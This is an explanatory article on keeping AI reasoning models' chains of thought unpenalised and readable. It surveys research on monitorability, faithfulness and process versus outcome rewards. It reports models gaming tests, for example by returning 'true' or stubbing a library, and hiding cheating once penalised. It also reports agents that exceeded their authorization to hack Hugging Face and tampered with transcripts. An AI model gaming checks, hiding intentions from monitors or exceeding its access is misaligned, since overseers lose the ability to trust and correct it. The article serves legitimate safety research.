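# Leaving AI models' written reasoning untrained and visible: the arguments, and how the practice has held up under competition

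## What a chain of thought is, and the separate practices at issue

A chain of thought is the text a reasoning model writes to work through a problem before it answers or acts. Reasoning models are large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, that developers have trained to do this at length. Most of the text is ordinary prose that people can read, and occasionally the model writes plainly that it is about to cheat on a task or mislead a user. To preserve this evidence, many safety researchers ask developers not to reward or punish a model for what it writes in its reasoning. Some also ask developers to let people outside the company read the reasoning.

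### Why hard problems go into written steps

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The model passes the text so far through a fixed stack of layers and ends with a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the whole stack again on the lengthened text. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, write this as a recursion. If TF stands for one pass through the model and x₁, …, xₙ for the prompt, then

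xₙ₊₁ = TF(x₁, …, xₙ), xₙ₊₂ = TF(x₁, …, xₙ, xₙ₊₁),

and so on. The chain of thought is simply the stretch of tokens that this loop writes before the answer.

In a transformer, the design of nearly all leading models, results move up from layer to layer and across to later positions in the text within one pass, but never back down. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, points out that a result from a high layer can re-enter a low layer only as a written token. A calculation with more consecutive steps than the layers can carry out in one pass therefore has to go through the text.

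A model might be given a row of five cups and a list of two hundred swaps, and asked for the final order. Each swap acts on the result of the one before. If the model must answer at once, it has only its layers to work with, and for a long enough list it has too few. If it writes down the order of the cups after every swap, each pass through the layers has to carry out only one swap. Li and colleagues trained small models on a problem of this type, and on others that theorists believe are inherently serial. A shallow model was enough when it could write out the steps, but models that couldn't do so needed many layers or failed outright. This matches their theory, in which the number of layers limits how many serial steps a model can perform without a chain of thought, and writing T tokens raises that limit to about T.

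That argument depends on widely believed but unproven conjectures about which problems are inherently serial. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) proves a result without those conjectures for one task, the composition of a long series of functions. A one-layer model with a chain of thought solves it with very few parameters, whereas a model with any fixed number of layers and no chain of thought needs vastly more once the series passes a length that depends on the number of layers. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports a matching experiment in which small transformers solved such problems perfectly at every input length with a written chain, but fell to chance when the experimenters erased it. Open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, also dropped back to the baseline without their chain.

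A person may still be unable to understand what passes through the text, because a model could in principle use English words as a private code. Korbak and colleagues expect models not to do this by default, since they learn from vast amounts of human writing and carry its conventions into their reasoning, but this is an empirical expectation that could prove wrong. The argument also covers only problems too hard for a model to solve in a single pass, and that limit changes. Inc. Russia reported in November 2026 that OpenAI researchers compared models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and found that newer ones can increasingly solve hard tasks without detailed written steps.

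### Rewarding the result and rewarding the reasoning

Before 2024, people mostly got a chain of thought by asking for one, with a prompt such as "let's think step by step". Reinforcement learning made long chains far more useful. In this kind of training, the model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes the tokens of high-scoring attempts more likely. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of its o1 model, gave the first prominent results. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of problems with one attempt each, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model.

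Those are two different models, and OpenAI published little about how it trained the second. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a cleaner comparison of one model before and after training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its experimental model R1-Zero received one reward for a correct final answer, or for code that passed a set of tests, and an equally weighted one for putting its reasoning between the right markers. Neither reward scored the reasoning itself. During training, the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew steadily longer, with more checking and backtracking. Partway through, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length, and both length and accuracy jumped. Nobody had told the model to write more, but longer reasoning led to correct answers more often, so the reward for correct answers reinforced it.

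A reward based only on the final answer or result is an outcome reward. Process supervision bases the training signal on the reasoning steps themselves. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues compared the two on school arithmetic in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), with human annotators marking the first serious mistake in each solution. The methods produced similar rates of wrong answers. But a model that learned from final answers alone, with only a handful of worked examples in its prompt, made at least one faulty step in 12.4% of the problems it got right, even after a separate scoring model had picked its best solution, compared with 3.8% for the process-supervised system. The annotators judged whether steps were correct. Developers can also score reasoning for length, style or offensive content, and Korbak and colleagues count all of these as process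 supervision.

A small coding task shows the difference. Suppose a developer asks a model for a function that returns the median of any list of numbers, and tests it on three lists. In its reasoning, the model writes, "The even-length case keeps failing. The tests only use three lists, so I'll return the expected answers for those." The resulting code does this, so it passes every test but doesn't work for any other list.

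An outcome reward gives the flawed solution a 1, the same as an honest one. R1's training algorithm compares each attempt with others at the same problem. If the other three attempts are two honest functions that pass and one that fails, the four rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with an average of 0.75. The flawed solution's reward is above that average, so training makes all of its tokens more likely, including the candid sentence about the tests.

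Now the developer adds a grader that reads the reasoning and takes off 1 for any stated plan to game the tests. The flawed attempt's code is unchanged and still passes, but the attempt's reward drops to 0. That is below the group's average, which is now 0.5, so training makes the attempt's tokens less likely, again in both the code and the reasoning.

### Three separate practices

A developer can decide separately whether to score the content of a model's reasoning, whether to keep that reasoning in readable text at all, and who can read it. Discussions of "preserving the chain of thought" tend to treat these three decisions as one.

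Reasoning is unpenalised when no part of training directly rewards or punishes the content of the chain of thought. People sometimes call such reasoning "untrained", which is too strong, because an outcome reward still strengthens whatever reasoning came before a good result. Developers may also first train a model to imitate sample reasoning, as DeepSeek did for R1 with thousands of examples. In its o1 announcement, OpenAI says it "cannot train any policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought", but it also describes teaching the model OpenAI's safety rules and how to reason about them. Both statements can be true if OpenAI taught the rules without scoring the reasoning, but the first does not mean that OpenAI did nothing to shape the reasoning.

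Whether reasoning stays readable depends partly on a model's design. A developer could build a model that does more of its reasoning inside the network, for example with recurrent depth, where information passes through some layers more than once before the model produces the next token. Reasoning can also become less readable without a change in design. R1-Zero's reasoning became hard to read and mixed English with Chinese when the model was trained with outcome rewards.

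Different groups can have different levels of access to a model's reasoning. The developer can read everything its model writes. Outside assessors may get the full text under certain conditions. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), OpenAI temporarily asked the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, to process full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. The institute considered its evaluations less effective and less comparable as a result. Paying customers who build products on a company's models can have a separate level of access. In its documentation page *Extended thinking*, Anthropic told customers in autumn 2025 to contact its sales team if they needed the full reasoning of Claude 4 models. Anyone can run an open-weight model and read all of its reasoning.

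Most users of commercial models get a reasoning summary, a shorter text usually written by another model. The raw reasoning is the chain of thought exactly as the model wrote it. Anthropic's documentation *Thinking*, as of late November 2026, states that a different model writes the summary, that many newer models return no reasoning text unless the customer asks for the summary, and that no display setting returns the raw chain of thought. The customer still pays for every token of the raw reasoning. OpenAI also bills for raw reasoning, which may run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, without returning it. A summary can show a user roughly how the model approached a problem, but it can also omit the one sentence about the three test lists, and a reader who has only the summary can't detect the omission.

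Some companies leave reasoning untrained but hide it, while others show it but train it. OpenAI says it applied no policy or preference training to o1's reasoning, but it hid the raw text from users. DeepSeek released R1's weights, so anyone can read the model's raw reasoning, but it scored that reasoning with two rewards during training. One measured the share of words in the target language, which made the text more readable but slightly reduced performance. The other came from a safety model that judged the whole response, including the reasoning, for harmful content. A lenient reader might excuse the language reward because it concerns form more than content, but the safety reward is process supervision in the full sense. Visibility can also vary within one company. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks firms that host its open-weight gpt-oss models to return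 the raw reasoning by default, but notes that OpenAI's own hosted models will not offer it "for the time being".

Two of the practices also conflict in R1's language reward, since DeepSeek made the reasoning readable by training on it. A more frequent conflict is between leaving reasoning unpenalised and giving wide access to it. Once users can read raw reasoning, the company has to answer for offensive or legally awkward passages, and training the model to stop writing them is an obvious remedy. This is why Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation on public access. They add that visible reasoning may also affect training indirectly. If the people who rate a model's answers can see its reasoning, the reasoning may influence their ratings, which then shape later training even where the reward depends only on answers.

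The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, treats the three decisions separately. It advises developers, all else equal, to avoid training reasoning to "look nice" and to prefer designs that need written steps for long serial reasoning. It does not recommend publishing the raw text, because doing so could create outside pressure to clean it up.

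### Monitorability and faithfulness

A monitor is a person or, more often, another model that reads a model's reasoning and actions to spot misbehaviour. Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect or predict the model's behaviour from its reasoning. It depends on the monitor as well as the text, since a strong monitor may catch what a weak one misses. Faithfulness is how well the written reasoning reports what determined the answer. Researchers commonly test it by planting a hint in a question, checking whether the hint changes the model's answer, and then checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

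A chain of thought can be useful to a monitor without being fully faithful. In the median example, a remark about a deadline in the task's files might have tipped the model towards cheating without being mentioned in its reasoning. Any monitor that reads the sentence about the three test lists will still catch the cheat. Conversely, a model that reasoned in a private code might faithfully record everything that drove its answer, but no monitor could use the record. In a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) argued that researchers overstate the problem of unfaithful reasoning because they often test on questions that need no written reasoning, where the text may play no part in producing the answer.

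Faithfulness is also the harder of the two to measure, because a direct check would require researchers to read the model's internal computation as a line of reasoning, which they cannot yet do well enough. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) propose using legibility and coverage as stand-ins for monitorability, with another model scoring each from 0 to 4. Legibility is whether the person who posed the question could follow the reasoning. Coverage is whether the text contains all the steps that person would need to reach the same answer. A complete proof in a language the user cannot read gets full marks for coverage and none for legibility, while a tidy summary of the reasoning could easily get the reverse.

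The team, all at Google DeepMind, scored only correct answers to hard questions, where the model had probably needed its written steps. Five reasoning models of 2025 averaged 97% to 100% of the maximum score for legibility and 95% to 99% for coverage. These models were not trying to hide anything. The team offers the scores as an early warning that a change in training or design has damaged the reasoning, and wants separate adversarial tests for models that might deliberately evade a monitor.

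## The case for leaving reasoning unpenalised

Opponents of penalising written reasoning predict that a model punished for writing about misbehaviour will stop writing about it before it stops misbehaving. The developer would then lose the evidence while the problem remained. These opponents still want developers to read the reasoning and act on it, for example by repairing a faulty test. They object only to using a monitor's findings from the reasoning in the reward.

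### How a penalty teaches silence

Korbak and colleagues argue that dangerous behaviour would probably need written steps too. In July 2025 they thought AI systems were unlikely to manage a sophisticated cyberattack, or to copy their own weights out of a company unnoticed, even with no safeguards in place. A system that could do such things would probably need to make long plans and store intermediate results. A transformer would store those results in its chain of thought, so at least part of a dangerous plan should appear there. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the worst harms always take that much reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes work.

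Training on outcomes alone puts no direct pressure on a model to keep such a plan out of its reasoning. If two attempts at the median function both cheat, but only one states its plan in its reasoning, both score 1 and the training algorithm treats them alike. Korbak and colleagues compare reasoning under this kind of training to the network's internal activations, which training also shapes only through their contribution to a good final answer. The reasoning can therefore contain things that training would penalise in an answer, such as an intention to cheat. The "step by step" text that people prompted older models to write was less trustworthy in this respect, because it was part of the model's ordinary output, and training had pushed all of that output to look helpful and harmless.

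Penalising stated plans makes training favour cheating without a stated plan over cheating with one. On a hard problem, a batch of four attempts might contain two honest attempts that fail and two cheats that pass, only one of which includes a stated plan. Without the penalty, the rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and training makes both cheats more likely by the same amount. If the stated plan incurs a deduction of 1, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1. Training then reinforces only the cheat without a stated plan, because only its reward is above the average of 0.25. On an easier problem, an honest attempt that passes would also earn 1, so the penalty would push the model towards both honest work and cheating without stating its plan.

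Penalising a model for reasoning about cheating should remove the evidence before it removes the cheating. A model can drop a sentence from its reasoning without learning anything new, but to stop cheating and keep its reward, it has to learn to solve the problem. Some cheats are too complicated to carry out without writing them down. In those cases, the model can still earn the reward by describing the plan in words that the monitor fails to recognise. A better monitor makes this harder, but as long as it makes mistakes, training will reinforce whatever reasoning happens to exploit them.

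### OpenAI's experiment of March 2025

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested this prediction in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They used GPT-4o to monitor one of the company's most advanced reasoning models as it trained on coding tasks. The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* describes several of the cheats. In one task, the model was supposed to program a complex test function, but it worked out that the tests checked only for successful completion and wrote a function that always returned "true". In another, it used a command that ended the program early while reporting success. When a task required it to work around pandas, a Python library for data analysis, it built an empty imitation of the library and replaced 19 project files with non-functional copies until every test passed.

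Two of these cheats spread to nearly all the training environments, and the researchers had to close the loopholes by hand. The model often wrote openly about what it was doing, in phrases such as "Let's hack", and GPT-4o caught more cheats when it could read the full reasoning than when it saw only the actions. A command that ends a program early can have an innocent purpose, and the reasoning shows why the model used it. GPT-4o was the less capable of the two models, but it could still usefully monitor the stronger one because that model wrote its intentions in plain English. This matters because developers will want to supervise models that are more capable than any monitor they trust.

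The researchers then penalised the model when the monitor found bad intentions in its reasoning. The model learned to leave those intentions out but kept exploiting the same kind of shortcut, which the monitor no longer detected. A developer who looked only at the monitor's alerts would have concluded that the training had worked.

This evidence comes from one company's model in early 2025, with one monitor, on tasks where a program can check the result. It shows that a penalty can hide cheating without removing it, but not how large the penalty must be to do this or how soon it happens. Four months later, Korbak and colleagues, including several OpenAI researchers, still listed the kinds and amounts of pressure that reasoning can withstand as an open question.

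### How far the damage goes, and whether it can be repaired

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) give figures for a similar case. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on short Python problems, rewarding it for passing tests it could see and for evading a monitor that read its reasoning. Hidden tests showed which solutions worked. In the version of the model that the team went on to study, 86.3% of solutions were cheats, and the monitor caught 1.4% of those. It also wrongly flagged 2.9% of the other solutions, so an alert was, if anything, weak evidence that a solution was not a cheat.

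The team wanted a badly damaged model to repair, so they chose this version, which cheated often and hid it well. The numbers therefore show how bad the outcome can be, but they are little evidence of how often it occurs. Still, the pattern matches OpenAI's, even though this model is much smaller and comes from a different company.

Rewarding brevity does less harm. Anwar and colleagues also trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to shorten its reasoning. They combined Emmons and colleagues' legibility and coverage scores into one score out of 4. This score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on a set of hard science questions after 200 training steps, and from 3.87 to 3.63 on AIME problems. Shortening removes steps a reader would want to see, but it doesn't selectively remove the incriminating ones.

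To repair the damage, the team used a reward that involves no monitor and no list of bad thoughts. For each prompt x, the model produces several pairs of reasoning z and output o. The reward for a pair is

r = (1/|o|) × [log p(o | x, z) − log (average of p(o | x, zₖ) over all the reasonings zₖ in the group)],

where |o| is the length of the output. It is high when the output is much more probable after its own reasoning than after the other reasonings for the same prompt. If the reasoning states a plan to return three memorised answers, code that does this becomes far more probable, so the pair scores well. Bland reasoning that could have come before any solution scores close to zero. A further constraint limits how far the model can change which outputs follow from a given text, and this makes it costly to invent a private code.

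After this training, the share of cheats fell to 26.6%. The monitor caught 37.4% of the remaining cheats, a large recovery from 1.4%, but still missed more than half. Its false-alarm rate was 3.9%. Because the method trains the reasoning directly but punishes no particular thought, a ban on penalties would allow it, while a ban on all training of reasoning would not.

### What 41 researchers asked for

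In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues made the argument in a position paper with 41 authors. Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, two of the best-known figures in machine learning, endorsed it.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish tasks on which a model has to write out its reasoning from tasks on which it merely tends to. The difference affects how much people can conclude when a monitor finds nothing. If a model cannot carry out a dangerous task without written steps, and people can follow those steps, then reasoning with no trace of the task is some evidence that the model isn't attempting it. If the model only tends to write out its reasoning, a monitor can still catch misbehaviour that would otherwise go unnoticed, but the absence of suspicious reasoning doesn't show that the model is behaving well. A model may also lose the tendency, for instance if it learns that it is being monitored.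 Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of the success of monitoring so far came from each kind of task.

A model that needs to write out its reasoning may still leave out the part that would alarm a reader. For example, a model that forecasts whether borrowers will repay might have to write out its arithmetic, yet never mention that it marks down applicants from one district. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, report failures of this general kind on realistic, hard prediction tasks. They divide a model's need for its reasoning into four levels, rather than treating it as a yes-or-no question, and find that monitoring can fail at each of the three lowest. Showing that a model does worse without its chain of thought therefore does not show that a monitor can rely on it.

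Korbak and colleagues also describe ways that a model's reasoning could become unreadable even if developers never penalise the chain of thought. More training on outcomes could make reasoning harder to read, as it did with R1-Zero, because the reward no longer comes from text that people wrote or judged. Designs such as recurrent depth could move reasoning inside the network.

This helps explain why they asked for measurement rather than an outright ban. They want developers to build standard tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the documents companies release about a new model's abilities and risks), and weigh the scores when deciding whether to train or release a model. If monitorability drops during training, a company might go back to an earlier version. If it releases a model whose design makes the reasoning harder to monitor, it should record why. A rule against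 ever training on the chain of thought would be simpler and stricter than their proposal, which allows a company to accept a small loss of monitorability if training on the reasoning steps has made the model behave much better.

### Pressure that arrives through the answer

A developer who never scores the reasoning can still change it by scoring the answer. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same weights usually produce both. Training a model to avoid certain statements in its answers may therefore lead it to avoid them in its reasoning too.

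Penalising the final message can also change the reasoning more mechanically. In the median function example, suppose a grader reads only the closing message to the user and deducts 1 if it admits to gaming the tests. An attempt whose reasoning spells out the plan will probably end in an admission more often than one whose reasoning omits it, so attempts that omit the plan score higher on average. Because the algorithm reinforces every token of a successful attempt, it also reinforces leaving the plan out of the reasoning, even though the grader never saw the reasoning.

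Drori and colleagues tested this in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2025). A judge model checked whether the model being trained was cheating, but could not see its reasoning or the code it ran. The trained model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning. Baker and colleagues had seen the same outcome, but in this experiment nothing penalised the reasoning directly.

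That is a problem for a rule against penalising reasoning, because developers still have to train answers. A company that wants its model to be polite, safe and useful has to reward answers that look that way, and some of that pressure may reach the reasoning. Fixing faulty tests can have a similar effect over time. If a company finds loopholes by reading the reasoning and closes them before the next training run, it removes the cheats that models write about and leaves the others. After several runs, most of the remaining cheats may be ones that don't appear in the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues compare this to evolutionary pressure. The effect is much weaker than that of a penalty in the reward, and few people would want developers to leave known loopholes open to avoid it.

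### Unpenalised reasoning can still leave out the cheat

The argument for leaving reasoning alone is that unpenalised reasoning contains more evidence of a model's intentions than penalised reasoning would, because outcome rewards give the model no direct reason to hide them. The evidence may still be incomplete, since outcome rewards also give the model no reason to state its intentions. Experiments on faithfulness had already found omissions in reasoning that nobody had penalised.

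In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three open-weight models with rewards that contradicted the instructions, without penalising their reasoning. In one task, the model was told to stay within a word limit but rewarded for going over. In another, it had to compare two responses that people had rated equally, and was rewarded for preferring the one from Google's Gemini to the one from Anthropic's Claude. In the third, it was told to write a correct program but rewarded only if the program passed some of the tests and failed others. By the end of training, the models followed the faulty reward in 87% of cases on average, compared with 5% for models trained on a correct one. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the cheats.

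The reasoning mostly dealt with the task as the prompt described it. Some models discussed how to stay under the word limit and then wrote answers up to three times too long. Training had rewarded this habit, and the models could follow it without writing out a plan. Their reasoning was not penalised, so they were not leaving the plan out to avoid a penalty.

That limits what the result shows about dangerous behaviour. A model can write too many words or prefer one style of answer without a chain of thought, so on these tasks a monitor could rely only on the model's tendency to explain itself. The flaws in the rewards were also stranger than most real ones. The coding reward was zero for a fully correct program, whereas an ordinary set of incomplete tests rewards honest and dishonest solutions equally. And the monitor had no access to the outputs, where a word count would have exposed the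 excess words. But a developer can run a word count only after someone has thought of that cheat, and the hope is that monitoring will also catch cheats nobody has thought of.

Yan and Hewitt's remedy leaves the reasoning unscored. A language model compares attempts that earned different rewards and guesses what the reward favours. The researchers then add that guess to the prompt during training. Monitorability rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. One model trained on the coding task wrote, "We need to produce buggy solution". The models seem to discuss whatever the prompt contains, so describing the real incentive there brings it into the reasoning.

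### How investigators used the reasoning after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, explains why. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning.

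The agents' reasoning and messages suggested that many of them already knew how to compute the secret string that the test asked for, but believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for getting it in the wrong way. They hoped to find out at Hugging Face how that scorer worked. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the design of the test could not have explained the agents' behaviour by itself. Their actions alone could also have been a search for an answer key.

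To see how common this motive was, METR had a language model label the motives that 100 agents gave in their reasoning around the time they joined the attack, allowing several per agent. The model found that 97 agents cited access to the scorer or information about it, 89 cited solutions or other agents' records, and 21 cited helping fellow agents. When asked to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for around 60% and solutions or records for roughly 30%.

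The reasoning also showed that agents often knew they were exceeding their authorization. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of its task. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a person, and none that tried.

The reasoning sometimes helped to check the record of actions. Some agents had found a way to make a transcript show a false result, or a different command from the one the machine ran. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, all of them small tests. In one, the agent noted in its reasoning that the false output had appeared in place of the real one.

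Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators left most of the analysis behind these findings to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made mistakes, often accepted the agents' point of view uncritically, and may have misled the investigators without their noticing. The investigators did not check the labels for the 100 agents in detail and could not fully interpret some passages of reasoning. The searches found frequent reasoning about evading automated security checks, but only rare, weak signs of reasoning about evading people. The first finding is firmer because it rests on specific passages, while the second could be wrong if the searches missed something or the agents did not write down their intentions.

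At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but they seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read the reasoning too. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought. The agents may have known of that policy, or may have learned in training that scorers don't look at reasoning. METR also thinks they could have picked up the idea from the published ExploitGym paper, and it does not claim to know which explanation is right.

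## The case against a rule on training reasoning

A critic can accept Baker and colleagues' finding that a model learned to hide its cheating when penalized, and still oppose a general rule against training on the chain of thought. One objection is that reasoning often omits what drove the answer, so the rule protects an incomplete record. Another is that the rule forbids training that might improve that record. A third is that the rule depends on developers being able to tell a model's reasoning from its messages and tool calls, which is getting harder.

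### The hint experiment

The best-known evidence that written reasoning is a poor record of how a model reaches its answers comes from Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Chen, Benton and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 test questions with hints about the answers. In experiments of this type, a hint may be a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C, metadata that contains the answer, or a visual mark beside one option.

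Researchers count only the questions where the model switches to the hinted answer. They then use a second model to check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

According to Exame, Claude mentioned the hint in an average of 25% of the cases where it had used one, and R1 in 39%. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often wrote false arguments for the wrong answer instead of disclosing that they had used the hint. This should worry a safety team more than an omission, because a reader who sees a plausible argument has less reason to keep checking.

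Researchers have also found unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models giving the same answer to two opposite questions and arguing differently each time, which is one sign of unfaithfulness. Reasoning models did better than older ones but were still not entirely faithful.

Many people still treat the written reasoning as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that built chains of thought into a model or dataset also treated them as a way to interpret the model, and that the share was 38% among medical AI papers. If that trust is misplaced, a rule against training the reasoning could add to a false sense of security while denying developers a training method.

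### What a missing hint shows

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that mention rates overstate how often reasoning is unfaithful. A short text can't list everything that influenced an answer, so reasoning that omits a hint may only be incomplete. Zaman and Srivastava first reproduced the usual result on three small open models, where the hint test classed at least 80% of the reasoning as unfaithful for every dataset and type of hint. They then checked whether the reasoning classed as unfaithful had affected the answer.

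One check replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changes, the text was contributing to it. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one model. Another check trains the model to forget individual reasoning steps and tests whether its answer changes. For the model that reached 60% on the first check, at least half of the chains of thought that the second could assess contained a step that affected the answer.

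They also measured how much of the hint's influence passed through the text. Let x be the question and xₕ the question with the hint. Let c be the reasoning the model writes without the hint, and cₕ the reasoning it writes with it. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then

direct effect = average of p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = average of p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c).

To measure the indirect effect, the researchers give the model the original question without the professor's opinion, followed by the reasoning it wrote after reading that opinion. If the probability of answer C rises from, for example, 10% to 40%, the reasoning carried some of the professor's influence even though it never mentions the professor. With the professor hint, the indirect effect differed reliably from zero for all three small models on every dataset. The results were less consistent for Qwen-3-32B, a larger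 reasoning model. When the hint was in the metadata, the reasoning it wrote made the hinted answer less likely.

When each model wrote 16 chains of thought after the professor hint, the chance that at least one mentioned the hint was close to 90% for Google's small Gemma model but stayed below 50% for the other two small models. Extra samples made little difference with the metadata and visual hints.

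These results count against the view that written reasoning has no effect on the answer, but they are less reassuring for anyone monitoring a model. If the professor's influence reaches the answer through an invented argument about chemistry, the reasoning affects the answer but doesn't reveal that influence. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), which inserts hints directly into the reasoning of three open models, makes both points. An agent also acts on one chain of thought, so a mention of the hint in one of 16 attempts helps only a developer who reruns the task. The model Zaman and Srivastava used to judge whether reasoning mentioned the hint was unreliable, with a precision of only 36% and a recall of 31%, although their conclusions held when they kept only reasoning with no words from the hint.

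METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) gives a reply that matters more for monitoring. METR repeated an earlier version of Anthropic's test, from the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card, and noticed that the models could understand the hints without writing anything down. Guessing could also distort the results. When METR gave Claude the same 198 multiple-choice questions twice without hints, Claude corrected 16 of its 52 wrong answers on the second attempt, and some of those corrections would have looked like hidden use of a hint in the original test. Anthropic's later paper corrects for random guessing, but METR points out that a model may rule out some of the options before guessing.

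METR therefore switched to hard mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and wrote clues that took some work to use. One gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. Across 21,272 attempts with clues that the models couldn't use without written steps, METR found only three in which a model may have neither shown the steps nor mentioned the clue. OpenAI's o3 acted as a monitor and saw the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. It detected 99.3% of the attempts that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. Detection was also about 99% for clues that needed no written steps, so a monitor can often recognise a shortcut that the model doesn't mention.

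METR's setup may have made detection easier than it would be in practice. Its prompts pushed the models hard to use the clues, and the attempts with and without clues came from different sets of prompts. METR also accepts that simple behaviour, such as taking a protected characteristic into account when reviewing a CV, may not show up in the reasoning. A company that wants to detect such bias shouldn't rely on the chain of thought, but that is a poor argument for penalising what the reasoning does reveal.

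### Training that makes reasoning more informative

If reasoning omits so much under outcome rewards, a developer might try training it to omit less. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) work out when this could help. Largely the same team later carried out the repair experiments described in the previous section.

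Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning and O the output. Let Y be the fact a monitor wants to know, such as whether a program games its tests. The mutual information I(O; Z | X) measures how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already has the prompt. Because Y depends only on the prompt and the output, this information splits into two parts:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X).

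I(Y; Z | X) measures how much the reasoning reveals about gaming the tests, and I(O; Z | Y, X) measures how much it reveals about the rest of the output. Neither can be negative, so if the reasoning shares no information with the output, both are zero and a monitor gains nothing by reading it. But shared information isn't enough for a monitor to detect gaming, because all of it may concern the rest of the output. For the median function, the reasoning might show whether the code sorts the list or calls a library, but not whether the code works on lists outside the tests.

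The theory also limits how much a monitor can gain. If δ is the improvement in accuracy that the best possible monitor gets from reading the reasoning as well as the prompt, then

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 × I(Y; Z | X)).

If I(Y; Z | X) is 0.02, measured with natural logarithms, the gain is at most 20 percentage points.

Real monitors do worse than the best possible one for two reasons. The information gap is the monitor's error in predicting the output from the reasoning, which would be large if the model wrote in a private code. Elicitation error is the monitor's error in judging an output. For example, it may predict that a program will return three memorised answers but accept the model's justification. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to matter more today, because current models are bad at writing in private codes. A model that monitors its own reasoning has no information gap, but it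 may still misjudge the output.

In theory, the best possible monitor never loses accuracy by reading a model's reasoning, but a real monitor did in a test by the UK AI Security Institute. According to Exame, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of GPT-6 Astra's violations in a simulation when it saw only the record of actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. The institute warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. OpenAI's system card gives neither the number of records nor a reason for the drop in accuracy, so outsiders can't tell which error was responsible.

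Anwar and colleagues propose a training method that adds a capped bonus to the ordinary reward. The bonus favours reasoning that makes the model's own output more predictable, and they calculate it with the measure that the team later used for repair.

They tried it on small Qwen models in tasks with deliberate loopholes. The coding task again rewarded passing visible tests and used a hidden test to expose cheating. In a mathematics task, the grader accepted any negative number as correct. In the last task, the model translated theorems into Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check, and the grader checked only that the result compiled, so even a theorem that stated only "True" would pass. A monitor read the reasoning, and the model earned more when the monitor classified it as not cheating.

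When the reward included the monitor but no bonus, the coding model cheated less for about 400 training steps, then learned to fool the monitor and went back to cheating. With the bonus, the model unlearned the cheating in the coding task and never started in the mathematics task. In the Lean task, it cheated less but didn't stop. On coding and mathematics, the monitor ended up almost as accurate as when the researchers used the true labels to reward reasoning that led the monitor to the right verdict.

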